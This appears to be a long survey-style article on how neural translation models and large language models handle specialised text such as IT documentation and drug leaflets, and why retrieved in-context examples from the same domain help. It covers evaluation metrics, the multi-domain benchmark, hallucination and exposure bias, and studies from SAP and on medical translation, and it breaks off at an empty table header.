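# How large language models handle specialised out-of-domain text, and why in-context examples from the same domain help

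## Domains, translation prompts and quality scores

Machine translation systems learn from large collections of existing text, and they do worse on text unlike most of it, such as software documentation, drug leaflets or statutes. Researchers call such material out-of-domain text. For years the usual remedy was to continue training the system on sentences from the new domain. With large language models, the general-purpose text generators behind chatbots, a user can instead place a few sentences from the same domain, each with its translation, before the new sentence. This often improves the output without further training.

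### What counts as a domain

A domain is a body of text that shares subject, genre and source. In most experiments, it is one corpus, a collection of texts from a single source. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) says a domain is customarily defined as a corpus from a specific source, which may differ from others in "topic, genre, style, level of formality, etc."

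Saunders (2021), in the survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, distinguishes three elements of a domain. Provenance is where the text comes from. Topic is its subject, which shows mostly in the vocabulary. Genre covers the text's function, syntax, style and register, which is the way people use language for a particular purpose and audience.

Software texts about the same task, such as opening a file, can differ in style. A German menu offers "Datei öffnen", with the verb in the infinitive, where an English menu has "Open File". An error message in the same program might read "Datei konnte nicht geöffnet werden", a clipped statement with no article. The manual addresses its reader politely and in full sentences, as in "Öffnen Sie die Datei". A translator who used the menu's conventions in the manual would produce something odd. News differs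 even more from these texts. Koehn and Knowles report that sentences in the standard news test sets average about 30 words and use formal language on a broad range of topics, while sentences in their IT corpus average nine words.

Texts under a single corpus label can vary a lot. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, point out that "medical text" may mean research papers or conversations between doctors and patients. To test how well corpus labels match differences in the language itself, they took 2,000 English sentences from each of five corpora, turned each sentence into a vector with a pretrained language model, and had an algorithm sort the vectors into five groups without access to the labels. With BERT, the groups matched the corpora for about 88% of sentences. The exceptions included two sentences from the IT corpus: "R65: Harmful: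 may cause lung damage if swallowed" was grouped with the medical sentences, and "At the end we say good bye" with film subtitles.

So the labels mostly correspond to something real, though not for every sentence. Researchers keep using them largely for convenience. *Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* (2026), a dissertation, defends provenance as a concrete and reproducible stand-in for the linguistic traits that go with it. This makes results somewhat ambiguous, because when examples "from the same domain" help, the cause may be the subject, the sentence patterns, or the habits of one particular group of translators. Saunders gives a case where only provenance matters, in which two customers of a translation company send in identical sentences but prefer different translations for certain terms.

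### Two kinds of translation system

A conventional translation model is an encoder-decoder network trained only on sentences paired with their translations, often millions of pairs. The encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, and the decoder uses them to produce the translation piece by piece. Translation is the network's only task, so the input doesn't need to include instructions.

A large language model has a more general job, which is to continue a text. It learns from enormous quantities of writing, most of it not paired with any translation, by predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). To get a translation out of it, the user writes a text whose natural continuation is the translation. This text is the prompt. An in-context example is a source sentence with its translation, placed in the prompt before the sentence that the user wants translated. Here is a prompt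 for a software string, in a format that Aycock and Bawden (2024), in *Topic-guided Example Selection for Domain Adaptation in LLM-based Machine Translation*, used with the open model Llama 2; the sentences are invented for illustration:

```
German: Datei konnte nicht gespeichert werden. = English: The file could not be saved.
German: Ordner konnte nicht gelöscht werden. = English: The folder could not be deleted.
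German: Datei konnte nicht geöffnet werden. = English:
```

This is a few-shot prompt because it includes two examples, and removing the first two lines would make it zero-shot. Aycock and Bawden also tried replacing the examples with an opening line that names the domain, such as "Software localization files". Prompts for chat models usually also include an explicit instruction to translate.

The model then extends the text one token at a time. In the simplest procedure, greedy decoding, it always outputs the most probable next token:

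```
ŷ_t = argmax_w P(w | E, x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_(t−1))
```

Here *E* stands for the examples, *x* for the source sentence, and *ŷ_1* to *ŷ_(t−1)* for the tokens of the translation so far; *w* ranges over the whole vocabulary. Without *E*, the same rule describes a conventional model, though many conventional systems instead use beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step and drops the least likely. The examples affect the translation only by changing the probabilities, while the model's parameters stay fixed.

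In the prompt above, the words "The", "file", "could", "not" and "be" all appear in the examples, but the model has to supply "opened" from what it learned in training. The examples also show which wording to choose. "Unable to open the file" would be an equally correct translation of the German, but both examples use "could not be". *In-context Examples Selection for Machine Translation* (Agrawal, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes how examples convey the task and its format, and can also carry information useful for the particular sentence being translated.

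A language model may keep generating text after it finishes a translation. Aycock and Bawden found that Llama 2 often repeated itself or added translations into other languages, so they cut its output at the first line break before scoring it, which raised the scores dramatically.

### Translation memories and fuzzy matches

The examples in a translation prompt can be static, meaning the same for every sentence in a test, or retrieved, meaning a search program picks them for their resemblance to each sentence. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of retrieving similar examples comes from the way translators work.

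Professional translators of repetitive material have long used a translation memory, a store of past translations that a program searches for sentences similar to a new one. If the memory holds the identical sentence, the translator can reuse the old translation. More often it offers a fuzzy match, a stored sentence that is similar but not identical. A common way to score similarity, which Saunders traces in machine translation to work from 2010, is to count the words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other, divide that count by the length of the longer sentence, and subtract the result from one. "Datei konnte nicht gespeichert werden" differs from "Datei konnte nicht geöffnet werden" in one word out of five, so it is an 80% match. If the memory holds the first sentence, translated as "The file could not be saved", the translator only has to change "saved" to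 "opened".

Agrawal and colleagues give an example from a drug leaflet, where the sentence to translate is "Welche Risiken sind mit Poulvac FluFend H5N3 RG verbunden?" A search of past translations finds the same question about another medicine, Sebivo, with the English "What are the risks associated with Sebivo?" By the edit count this is only a 56% match, because the names differ in length, but it contains everything except the name. A translator would edit the old version, whereas a language model with that pair in its prompt generates a new translation, which may not follow the match.

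### The multi-domain benchmark

Much of the evidence on domains comes from one set of German-English test data. Koehn and Knowles assembled it in 2017 from OPUS, a public repository of translated text, to see how systems trained on one domain would perform on another. They chose five very different corpora. The IT corpus consists of manuals and localisation files from the GNOME and KDE desktop environments, the programming language PHP, the Ubuntu operating system and the OpenOffice suite. Localisation files list the menu labels, messages and other interface strings that volunteers translate for each language.

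Aharoni and Goldberg found that earlier splits of this data put many of the same sentences in both the training and test sets, so a system could do well on the test by memorising. In the original split, 945 of the 1,856 IT test sentences also occurred in the training data. In a later split by another group, the overlap for the Koran reached 97%. Aharoni and Goldberg therefore divided the data again, with no sentence shared between training and test, and allowed only one translation for each source sentence. The second rule shrank the Koran corpus, which contains multiple translations of the same verses, from 533,128 pairs to 17,982.

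| Domain | Content | Words per sentence (2017 version) | Training pairs (2020 split) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT | Manuals and localisation files of open-source software | 9.0 | 222,927 |
| Law | European Union legislation | 25.3 | 467,309 |
| Medical | Documents of the European Medicines Agency | 12.9 | 248,099 |
| Koran | Translations of the Koran | 20.5 | 17,982 |
| Subtitles | Film and television subtitles | 8.2 | 500,000 (from 14.5 million) |

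Each domain also has 2,000 sentences for development and 2,000 for testing. In experiments with language models, researchers usually retrieve in-context examples from the training pairs. In the 2020 split, no test sentence also appears in the training pairs, though very similar ones may.

### How the quality scores work

Human judgement is the most reliable measure of a translation, but it is slow and expensive, so nearly every experiment relies on automatic scores. Most of these compare the output with a reference, which is a human translation. The software string from the prompt above shows which translations score well. Suppose the reference is "The file could not be opened." and two systems produce "File could not be opened." and "Unable to open the file." A user of the program would be happy with either.

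BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in *BLEU* (2002), computes the fraction of word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. A word counts as a match only as many times as it appears in the reference, so an output of "the the the" gains little from the repetition. BLEU then multiplies the geometric mean of the four fractions by a brevity penalty, which is *e*^(1 − *r*/*c*) when the output length *c* is less than the reference length *r*. The result lies between 0 and 1, though most papers now multiply it by 100.

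ChrF instead compares sequences of up to six characters. It combines the fraction of the output that occurs in the reference with the fraction of the reference that occurs in the output, giving more weight to the second. The two translations score as follows if we count the full stop as a word and ignore capitals.

| | "File could not be opened." | "Unable to open the file." |
|---|---|---|
| Single words shared | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
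| Two-word sequences | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Three-word sequences | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Four-word sequences | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| BLEU | 85 | 0 |
| chrF | 88 | 34 |

The extreme score of zero comes from the geometric mean, which is zero if any one fraction is zero. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets, where the counts from all sentences are pooled and zeros almost never occur. In such a pool, the paraphrase would contribute 4 matches out of 18 and the other version 18 out of 18, so the paraphrase would still count as a much worse translation purely because of its wording. ChrF penalises the paraphrase less because it matches "open" inside "opened", but the gap between the two versions is still wide.

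Papineni and colleagues knew about this and expected it to even out, since BLEU treats all systems alike and a test set can draw on several translators with different styles. Neither reason is very reassuring here, because the benchmark has one reference per sentence, often in the fixed phrasing of a single source, and a system with examples of that phrasing in its prompt has an advantage over one without. Later sections discuss how much of the measured gain comes from this advantage.

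COMET, introduced by Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) in *COMET*, is a neural network that takes the source sentence, the output and the reference, and predicts the rating a human would give. It learns from past ratings by human judges, who rated quality rather than counting overlap, so "Unable to open the file." should score close to its rival. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, found that a good German-English system averaged 0.855 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a file of empty lines got 0.353. They also found that an outdated version of the software could shift a system's score by four points out of a hundred, so COMET scores from different papers may not be comparable.

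MetricX, a family of metrics from Google, also predicts human judgement, but it scores errors, so lower is better. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *MetricX-24*, trained it largely on ratings by professional annotators, who mark each error in a translation and grade its severity. A minor error generally adds 1 point and a major one 5, and MetricX-24 scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25. An annotator who considered the lost past tense in "Unable to open the file." a minor error would give the sentence a 1. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version, which removes the upper limit of 25 so that scores for long passages can reflect more errors.

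A one-point difference means different things on different metrics. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared metric scores with human judgements of which system was better, using 6,530 pairs of systems. For a metric to agree with the human judgement 80% of the time, the higher-scoring system had to lead by about 2.3 points of BLEU, 1.6 of chrF, or 0.56 of the 2022 version of COMET on a scale of 100. A lead of 2 BLEU points matched the human judgement about 90% of the time when the systems were successive versions of one another, but only about 55% of the time, close to chance, when they were unrelated. A language model and a conventional translation model are unrelated systems, so a small BLEU gap between them is weak evidence that one translates better.

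## Why conventional translation models fail outside their training domain

Koehn and Knowles trained a separate German-English system on each of the benchmark's five corpora, and a sixth on all of them together, then ran every system on every test set. They did this for both neural networks and phrase-based statistical systems, which neural networks were then replacing. A phrase-based system stores a table of short phrases with their possible translations and a probability for each. To translate a sentence, it splits the sentence into phrases from the table and combines their translations, and a separate language model gives higher scores to combinations that read well. The system copies any word missing from the table into the output untranslated.

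These are the BLEU scores, with the neural system first and the statistical one second. Each row is a test set, and each column shows what the systems were trained on:

| Test set | All five | Law | Medical | IT | Koran | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 30.5 / 32.8 | 31.1 / 34.4 | 3.9 / 10.2 | 1.9 / 3.7 | 0.4 / 1.8 | 7.0 / 9.9 |
| Medical | 45.1 / 42.2 | 12.1 / 18.2 | 39.4 / 43.5 | 6.5 / 5.3 | 0.0 / 2.1 | 9.3 / 17.8 |
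| IT | 35.3 / 44.7 | 3.5 / 6.9 | 2.0 / 8.5 | 42.1 / 39.8 | 0.0 / 2.3 | 9.2 / 13.6 |
| Koran | 17.9 / 17.9 | 1.3 / 2.2 | 0.6 / 2.0 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 15.9 / 18.8 | 9.0 / 8.4 |
| Subtitles | 26.4 / 20.8 | 2.8 / 6.0 | 1.4 / 5.8 | 3.9 / 4.7 | 1.0 / 5.5 | 25.9 / 22.1 |

The neural system trained on IT text scored 42.1 on IT text and between 1.8 and 6.5 on the other domains. Among the neural systems trained on other domains, the one trained on subtitles did best on IT text, scoring 9.2. The statistical systems also did poorly outside their domains, but they beat the neural ones in 17 of the 20 mismatched pairings of training and test domains. The overlap between training and test sentences in this version of the data inflates the in-domain scores, but it can't explain drops of this size.

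The scores don't show how strange the outputs were. For the subtitle "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"), the neural IT system produced "Switches to paused" and the neural Koran system produced "Take heed of your own souls." The statistical medical system produced "Schaue by dich around", which is also useless, but any reader can see that the translation failed.

Two years later, neural and statistical systems performed about equally outside their training domain. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) trained a Transformer, by then the standard network design, on medical text only and tested it on the other four domains. It averaged 11.7 BLEU, against 11.8 for a statistical system. The statistical system was still ahead on IT (21.4 to 17.1), while the Transformer led on law (25.3 to 19.8). Both systems remained far below their in-domain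 scores of about 60. As a control, Müller and colleagues also trained a neural model on all five domains, and it scored 44.7 on the same IT test set. The medical model therefore did poorly on IT because it lacked something that IT training data would have supplied, not because the sentences were unusually hard to translate.

### New words, misleading fragments and new senses

Conventional translation models fail outside their training domain partly because they lack vocabulary. These errors are easiest to trace in a statistical system, because one can look up whether a word and its correct translation are in the table. Irvine, Morgan and colleagues (2013) did this in *Measuring Machine Translation Errors in New Domains* for a French-English system trained on Canadian parliamentary debates. The system translated "mode et voie(s) d'administration", a phrase from European drug documentation,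 as "fashion and voie(s) of directors". The reference translation is "method and route(s) of administration", and the system got each of the three content words wrong for a different reason. "Voie(s)" didn't occur in the debates. "Mode" did, but never with the translation "method". "Administration" had occurred with the right translation, but "directors" had a higher probability.

On the medical text as a whole, the system translated 56% of words correctly, compared with 68% on parliamentary text. Of the medical words, 9% were wrong because the French word was new, 16% because the word was familiar but its right translation was not, and 19% because the system chose another translation in its table over the right one. Irvine and colleagues attribute most of the loss from changing domain to new words and new senses, since a system makes many errors of the last type even on text from its own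 domain. They also found that after adding medical training data, over a quarter of the words that had failed for being new still failed because the correct translation was still missing.

Many familiar words have different meanings in IT text. The German word "Ordner" means a folder in software and a steward at a football match. A model trained on text where the word appears only in match reports could translate "Ordner konnte nicht gelöscht werden" as "The steward could not be deleted."

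Neural models instead break unknown words into pieces. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in the training text, so common words end up whole and rare ones stay in fragments. In a separate test on news, Koehn and Knowles found that a neural system correctly translated 60% of the words absent from its training data, against 53% for a statistical system. Many of these words were names, which only need copying, but the neural system also translated "choreographiertes", split into "chore", "ograph" and "iertes", as "choreographed".

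The neural system did worse with "einkesselte", which means that the police closed in on someone. It translated the word as "stabbed". It had split the word into "ein", "kes", "sel" and "te", breaking up "Kessel" (cauldron), the one part that might have given a clue to the meaning. The statistical system left the word in German, which at least shows the reader where the problem is.

The rules for splitting words into pieces also come from a corpus, so they may suit a new domain badly. *Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* tests seven combinations of splitting rules and vocabulary (the list of pieces that the model can read and write) on a model trained on 12.7 million general English-German sentence pairs and then on 248,099 medical pairs. Taking both the rules and the vocabulary from the medical text gave the best result, 54.8 BLEU. Keeping both from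 the general text gave 53.6, but the difference may well be noise (p ≈ 0.15 in the dissertation's own significance test). Combining medical splitting rules with a vocabulary from the general corpus gave only 46.6, so consistency between the two seems to matter more than having the ideal pieces. On general text, the best medical model fell from 33.9 to 7.7 BLEU, while the model that kept its original rules and vocabulary fell to 13.1.

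Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, though. In the experiment by Müller and colleagues, about 20% of the words in the IT test set and 2% of those in the medical test set were new to the medical model. The Koran and subtitle test sets had slightly fewer new words than IT, at 18 to 19%, yet the model scored 1.1 and 3.4 BLEU on them, compared with 17.1 on IT.

### Unfamiliar sentence forms

Text can also be unfamiliar in form, such as short interface strings given to a model trained on full sentences. The best evidence on form concerns length, which is easy to control. In *Sequence Length is a Domain*, Variš and Bojar (2021) sorted English-Czech training data by length and trained a separate Transformer on each group. Every model did best on test sentences about as long as those it had trained on. For example, a model trained on sentences of 71 to 80 tokens produced output up to ten times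 too long when the correct translation had ten tokens or fewer.

Variš and Bojar found the same problem with a task that needs no knowledge of language, copying strings of zeros and ones. After training on strings of 11 to 15 characters, the model copied new strings of that length perfectly, but it got only 63% of shorter strings right and none of the longer ones. Ordinary training corpora contain sentences of all lengths, and a model they trained on the full corpus did well at every length. Failure on unfamiliar lengths is a greater risk for a model trained on a single narrow domain.

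### Fluent text unrelated to the source

Researchers call output like "Take heed of your own souls" a hallucination, a translation that reads well but has little or nothing to do with the source. The problems described so far don't fully explain it, because a model that doesn't know a word might be expected to produce a bad translation rather than a good sentence about something else.

To see how common hallucinations were, Müller and colleagues had the first author judge 100 sentences per domain without knowing which system had produced them. Outside the medical domain, 35% of the neural translations were at least partly fluent but failed to convey the source, compared with 4% of the statistical ones. In the medical domain, both figures were 2% or lower. One sentence that means "But be subtle about it" became a statement about pharmacokinetic parameters in patients with renal impairment.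 With a single judge, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be explained by personal judgement alone. It also shows that the two kinds of system failed in different ways, even though their BLEU scores were tied.

Müller and colleagues attribute the difference to how the systems work. A statistical system has an explicit mechanism that makes it account for the source words. A neural decoder is in effect an English language model that also receives a representation of the German sentence, but nothing forces it to use that representation. If the German is unlike anything in the training data, the representation may carry little usable information, but the decoder can still continue from the English it has already produced.

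The usual training method makes this worse. For each sentence pair, training adjusts the parameters *θ* to reduce the loss

```
L(θ) = − Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1); θ)
```

where *x* is the source and *y* the reference translation. At every step the model predicts the next token after a correct beginning. If the reference is "The file could not be opened", it learns to predict "opened" after "The file could not be", even if it would have started the sentence differently itself. In use there is no reference, so each prediction follows the model's own earlier output, mistakes included. This mismatch is called exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to correct beginnings.

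A translation model trained on drug leaflets can produce stock phrases from those leaflets when given unrelated text. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) found that such a model produced "Do not drive or use machines" for a German verse of the Koran that tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth. The verse contains "nicht" ("not"), which was apparently enough to start the warning. In leaflets, "Do not drive" is nearly always followed by "or use machines", so the model could finish the phrase regardless of what the source said.

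They measured the effect by comparing the probabilities that the medical model gave to correct English translations of out-of-domain sentences with those it gave to random English medical sentences of the same length. The model gave clearly higher probabilities to the correct translations for the first few tokens, but after that it gave both sets similar probabilities. This meant that once a translation had begun wrongly, the later steps did very little to penalise it. With medical source sentences, the model favoured the correct opening much more strongly, so hallucinations rarely started.

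This also explains why beam search can produce more hallucinations when it keeps more partial translations, even though a wider search should help. In one of their models, the share of hallucinations out of domain rose from 27% with one candidate to 33% with four and 39% with fifty. A wide beam can keep an unrelated sentence with an improbable opening long enough for its more probable later words to make up the difference in score. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) supports the general account using a different method. It divides each prediction into contributions from the source and from the earlier output, and finds that models with exposure bias rely too heavily on the earlier output.

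### Minimum risk training

If the trouble comes from training only on correct beginnings, one remedy is to train the model on complete translations of its own. Wang and Sennrich did this with minimum risk training, an older method that they applied after the usual training. For each source sentence the model generates several candidate translations, four in their experiments. A loss Δ compares each candidate *ỹ* with the reference, here as one minus a sentence-level version of BLEU. Training then reduces the expected loss, or risk:

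```
R(θ) = Σ_ỹ Q(ỹ | x; θ) · Δ(ỹ, y)

Q(ỹ | x; θ) = P(ỹ | x; θ)^α / Σ_y′ P(y′ | x; θ)^α
```

Both sums run over the sampled candidates. *Q* rescales the model's probabilities so that they add up to one, and α controls how strongly *Q* favours the most likely candidate. For example, if a hallucination has a loss of 0.9, a decent translation has a loss of 0.1, and *Q* gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the risk is 0.58. Shifting the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8 lowers the risk to 0.26, so training adjusts the parameters in that direction. This penalises the hallucination as a whole sentence, even if each word was predictable from the one before.

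Wang and Sennrich had two German speakers judge 500 out-of-domain translations from each system. Hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% in one version of the model and from 33% to 26% in another, which differed only in its use of label smoothing, a common training adjustment. The in-domain rate was already only 1 to 2%. BLEU rose by less than a point outside the domain and hardly changed within it. The drop in hallucinations was statistically significant, but more than a quarter of the out-of-domain translations were still hallucinations, so exposure bias is probably one cause among several.

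*Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022) attributes hallucinations mainly to the encoder. In its tests of how well the encoder's word vectors captured the right translations, accuracy was about 15 points lower for sentences that led to hallucinations than for sentences in general. It also counted hallucinations for 868 of 2,000 IT test sentences, but only 121 of 2,000 from law. The two explanations are compatible, since a decoder that gets little useful information from the encoder may rely more on the words it has already produced.

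A later remedy ties the output more closely to the source. In *Progressive Translation*, Wang, Liu and Lam (2023) trained a model to write a crude word-by-word translation, a reordered version and the finished sentence, in varying orders. They then chose the finished sentence that agreed best with the others. A model trained on TED talks improved from 14.7 to 17.7 BLEU on IT text but lost 1.6 points on TED talks.

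### Which causes remain in large language models

The systems in these experiments were trained on one narrow corpus, often with well under a million sentence pairs. A large language model is trained on a much wider range of text, which very probably includes "Ordner" in both senses. Its typical mistake should therefore be like "directors" for "administration", where the model can produce the right translation but gives another one a higher probability.

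*Salute the Classic* (2024) retests the challenges that Koehn and Knowles described. It takes Llama 2, a 2023 model with only 0.17% German in its training text, and trains it further on one domain at a time. Long sentences were no longer a problem, but performance still dropped sharply when a version translated text from outside its domain. The version trained on IT translated "Folienverpackung", the foil pouch around a medical pipette, as "slide pack", because "Folie" is also the German word for a slide in presentation software. The version trained on medical text turned the scene of a crime into the scene of an accident. It also translated an IT heading as "Prediction method" where the reference has "Method to calculate forecast", which differs more in style than in meaning.

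In *Salute the Classic*, Llama 2 was more accurate than a conventional model on common words but less accurate on most of the rarest ones, and a larger version did worse still. The groups of rarest words contain only 11 to 80 words each, so the exact figures are uncertain. A model trained on more German might do better.

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) reports that the March 2023 version of ChatGPT produced different kinds of hallucinations from conventional models. When it hallucinated, it mostly wrote in the wrong language, added extra text or failed to translate at all. Exposure bias can also arise in language models, since they too learn from existing text, but developers now often add training on the model's own output. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference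 Optimization* (Tang, Chatterjee and Garg, 2025) describes such training for a translation model built on Llama 2. Before the extra training, the model hallucinated on 0.01% of English news sentences when translating into German and on 0.46% when translating into Chinese. Training it to prefer sound translations over its own hallucinations removed 96% of them on average. Those rates come from news and an automatic detector, so they are weak evidence about software documentation, where some of the triggers that Tang and colleagues identified, such as web addresses and words in capitals, are common.

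Language models still fail as the older models did when a language has very little training text. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that language models often hallucinated when translating into English from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, in many cases throughout the test set of medical conversations. Many of the hallucinations had religious themes, perhaps because much of the available text in those languages is religious.

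## How large language models perform on IT documentation and other specialised text

Much software documentation is on the web, which gives a large language model an advantage over a conventional model trained on one narrow corpus. Open-source projects publish their manuals, and the translated files of GNOME and KDE have been in OPUS for years. The training text of a recent model very probably includes many sentences like "Datei konnte nicht geöffnet werden", perhaps some next to a translation. It may also include the benchmark's IT test set, which comes from the same public files. If so, the model's scores on that set are somewhat inflated.

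### What web text leaves out

Public documentation often exists in only one language. Adejumo, Johnson and Guizani (2025), in *Bridging Language Gaps in Open-Source Documentation with Large-Language-Model Translation*, searched open-source projects for proposals to translate the README, the file that introduces a project to new users. They found 24 in 500 smaller projects, but surely missed some because they searched only for titles containing "translate README". Translations also go out of date. In 20 cases from large projects, the English file received a median of 8.5 further changes in the six months after a translation was accepted, and the translation received none.

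A company's interface strings and translation memories usually aren't public, even if its manuals are. A model can have seen every word of "Item masters in catalog", a string from the business software company SAP, without having seen the French term that SAP uses for an item master. Some communities also prefer particular terms. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (Liao and Melero, 2026) gives the example of a "pull request", a proposed change to a program's code. Spanish-speaking developers use the English term, but a general translation system may produce "solicitud de extracción", which is understandable but doesn't match the term they see on screen.

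Liao and Melero also give a rough idea of how often a model's first choice of term is the required one. They collected training examples from medical glossaries and European drug documentation, and had their own 7-billion-parameter translation model translate each one without a glossary. In 47.5% of the examples, the output already contained every required term. The model is small, but the text is public and the subject is well covered on the web.

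What counts as specialised also changes over time. In 2019 no translation system could have learned the vocabulary of COVID-19, because it didn't exist yet. The pandemic then put a lot of such text on the web, and researchers released translated collections of it, several of which appear in the training data of *Domain-Specific Translation with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024). A COVID leaflet should now be fairly ordinary material for a language model, but this is an inference from the available text, and confirming it would require comparing models trained before and after 2020. Software text can also become less familiar to a model, since a new release may introduce feature names that don't appear in older training text.

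### The SAP study

The most detailed test on a company's own software text comes from SAP. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of LLM Domain Adaptation for Business IT Machine Translation*, Eschbach-Dymanus, Essenberger and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could replace the conventional translation model that SAP already used. The conventional model had learned from millions of sentence pairs, including the company's translation memories.

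Their main test set had 2,000 English segments from interface strings and help texts to translate into French. They used segments that differ from the training data in date and in the mix of texts, as new material at a company would, instead of setting aside a random part of the training data. For comparison, they also used FLORES, a public test set of general text.

For the few-shot prompts, they turned each English segment into a vector with a small language model and retrieved the five most similar segments from SAP's training data, along with their French translations. The scores below are out of 100.

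| System | SAP text, COMET | SAP text, BLEU | General text, COMET | General text, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B, no examples | 75.7 | 28.3 | 78.0 | 24.3 |
| Llama-2 13B, five examples | 84.3 | 50.3 | 76.7 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 84.2 | 49.8 | 89.1 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4, five examples | 86.6 | 56.0 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
| SAP's own model | 88.8 | 68.6 | 86.7 | 49.0 |

Without examples, GPT-4 beat SAP's model on general text but trailed it on SAP text by 4.6 COMET points and 18.8 BLEU points. Five examples closed about half of the COMET gap and a third of the BLEU gap.

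The BLEU gap was still 12.6 points with examples, much wider than the COMET gap. Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues take BLEU here as a sign of correct terminology and style. That's reasonable for software, because readers have a problem if the manual and the screen use different names for the same button, even if the translation is otherwise good. SAP's model had an advantage, though, because it learned from translations by the same company that supplied the references.

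Llama-2 gained much more than GPT-4, and with five examples it did as well as GPT-4 did with none. Some of this gain probably has little to do with SAP. The same SAP examples raised Llama-2's BLEU on general text from 24.3 to 31.0, where SAP's vocabulary can't have been much help, while its COMET fell slightly. The examples most likely made the format of the task clearer to a model that hadn't handled it well. GPT-4's scores on general text fell by 0.8 COMET points and 1.4 BLEU points.

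### Training a language model on SAP's text

Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues then trained Llama-2 13B on SAP's translations. They began with 10,000 to 90,000 segments, which the model went through three times. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's parameters, with two methods that need fewer computing resources. LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. QLoRA does the same but stores the frozen parameters at lower precision to save memory.

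Training on even 10,000 segments greatly improved the scores over the zero-shot model, probably because the model quickly adjusted to the prompt and the task. With full fine-tuning on 90,000 segments, it scored higher than GPT-4 on SAP text. With 200,000 and 400,000 segments, it scored close to SAP's own model but no higher. Results were much the same for translation into Japanese and Slovak.

QLoRA did much worse. Its best version, trained on 90,000 segments, reached 45.8 BLEU on SAP text, below the 50.3 that Llama-2 got without fine-tuning when given five retrieved examples. Enlarging the added matrices didn't improve QLoRA, but it did improve LoRA, which keeps the frozen parameters at full precision. However, LoRA approached the performance of full fine-tuning only when the matrices were so large that it no longer saved much computation.

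With both full fine-tuning and QLoRA, scores kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling brought a similar gain. Xu and colleagues (2023), by contrast, found that a smaller Llama-2 stopped improving after about 10,000 pairs of general text. Model size may partly explain the difference, but Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues think the kind of text matters more. They think the model already has the knowledge it needs for general text and training only has to teach it to use that knowledge, whereas SAP's text contains rare or entirely new information that the model has to learn from the pairs themselves. If they are right, this also explains why web text alone doesn't close the gap.

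Training on SAP text had a milder effect on the translation of general text than putting SAP examples in the prompt did. All the fine-tuned models translated general text better than the original Llama-2, although with full fine-tuning the scores began to fall slightly beyond 30,000 segments.

For 300 sentences, two professional translators who knew SAP's texts corrected the output of GPT-4, the Llama-2 version trained on 200,000 segments, and SAP's model to check the automatic scores. The amount of editing each system needed largely agreed with those scores. SAP's model therefore saves translators work compared with the other two, as well as matching the reference translations more closely.

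### Medical text

*Domain-Specific Translation with Open-Source Large Language Models* compares how well public language models and NLLB-200, a conventional translation model from Meta that covers 200 languages, translate medical texts. The NLLB-200 version has 3.3 billion parameters, and most of the language models have 7 or 8 billion. The texts are translated from English to French, from English to Portuguese, and between English and Swahili in both directions.

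NLLB-200 beat all the language models of about 8 billion parameters in three of the four translation directions when those models were given no examples. The exception was French, where the result was closer to a draw. The French scores below list BLEU first and COMET second. The COMET scores use the 2020 version of the metric, so they can't be compared with the SAP ones.

| System | No example | One retrieved example |
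|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 3.3B | 41.4 / 59.3 | 43.0 / 55.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 34.4 / 59.4 | 48.5 / 72.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 39.7 / 66.8 | 51.9 / 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 42.6 / 69.6 | 53.6 / 79.3 |
| NLLB-200 3.3B, fine-tuned | 53.1 / 83.8 | 53.7 / 81.2 |
| Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned | 49.7 / 77.9 | 54.8 / 79.8 |

Llama-3 8B scored less than a tenth of a point above NLLB-200 on COMET but 7 points below it on BLEU. A single retrieved example moved Llama-3 8B ahead on BLEU, adding 14 points to its score but fewer than 2 to that of NLLB-200, whose original training didn't include prompts of this kind. The fine-tuned versions in the table were trained on 100,000 medical pairs, each with a similar pair attached. They matched or beat Llama-3.1 405B, which is more than 50 times the size of Llama-3 8B.

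Further training on medical text is evidently not enough to make a model good at translating it. BioMistral, a version of the language model Mistral 7B trained further on biomedical research papers, scored 24.1 BLEU on the same French test with no example, against 30.6 for plain Mistral.

### Code, links and formatting

Software documentation also has parts that must not change in translation, a difficulty that quality scores mostly don't capture. Adejumo and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate 50 README files from popular projects into German. They prompted the models to keep code blocks, links and formatting exactly as they were. A program then compared each translation with the original and gave it three scores out of 100.

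| | Code | Links | Formatting |
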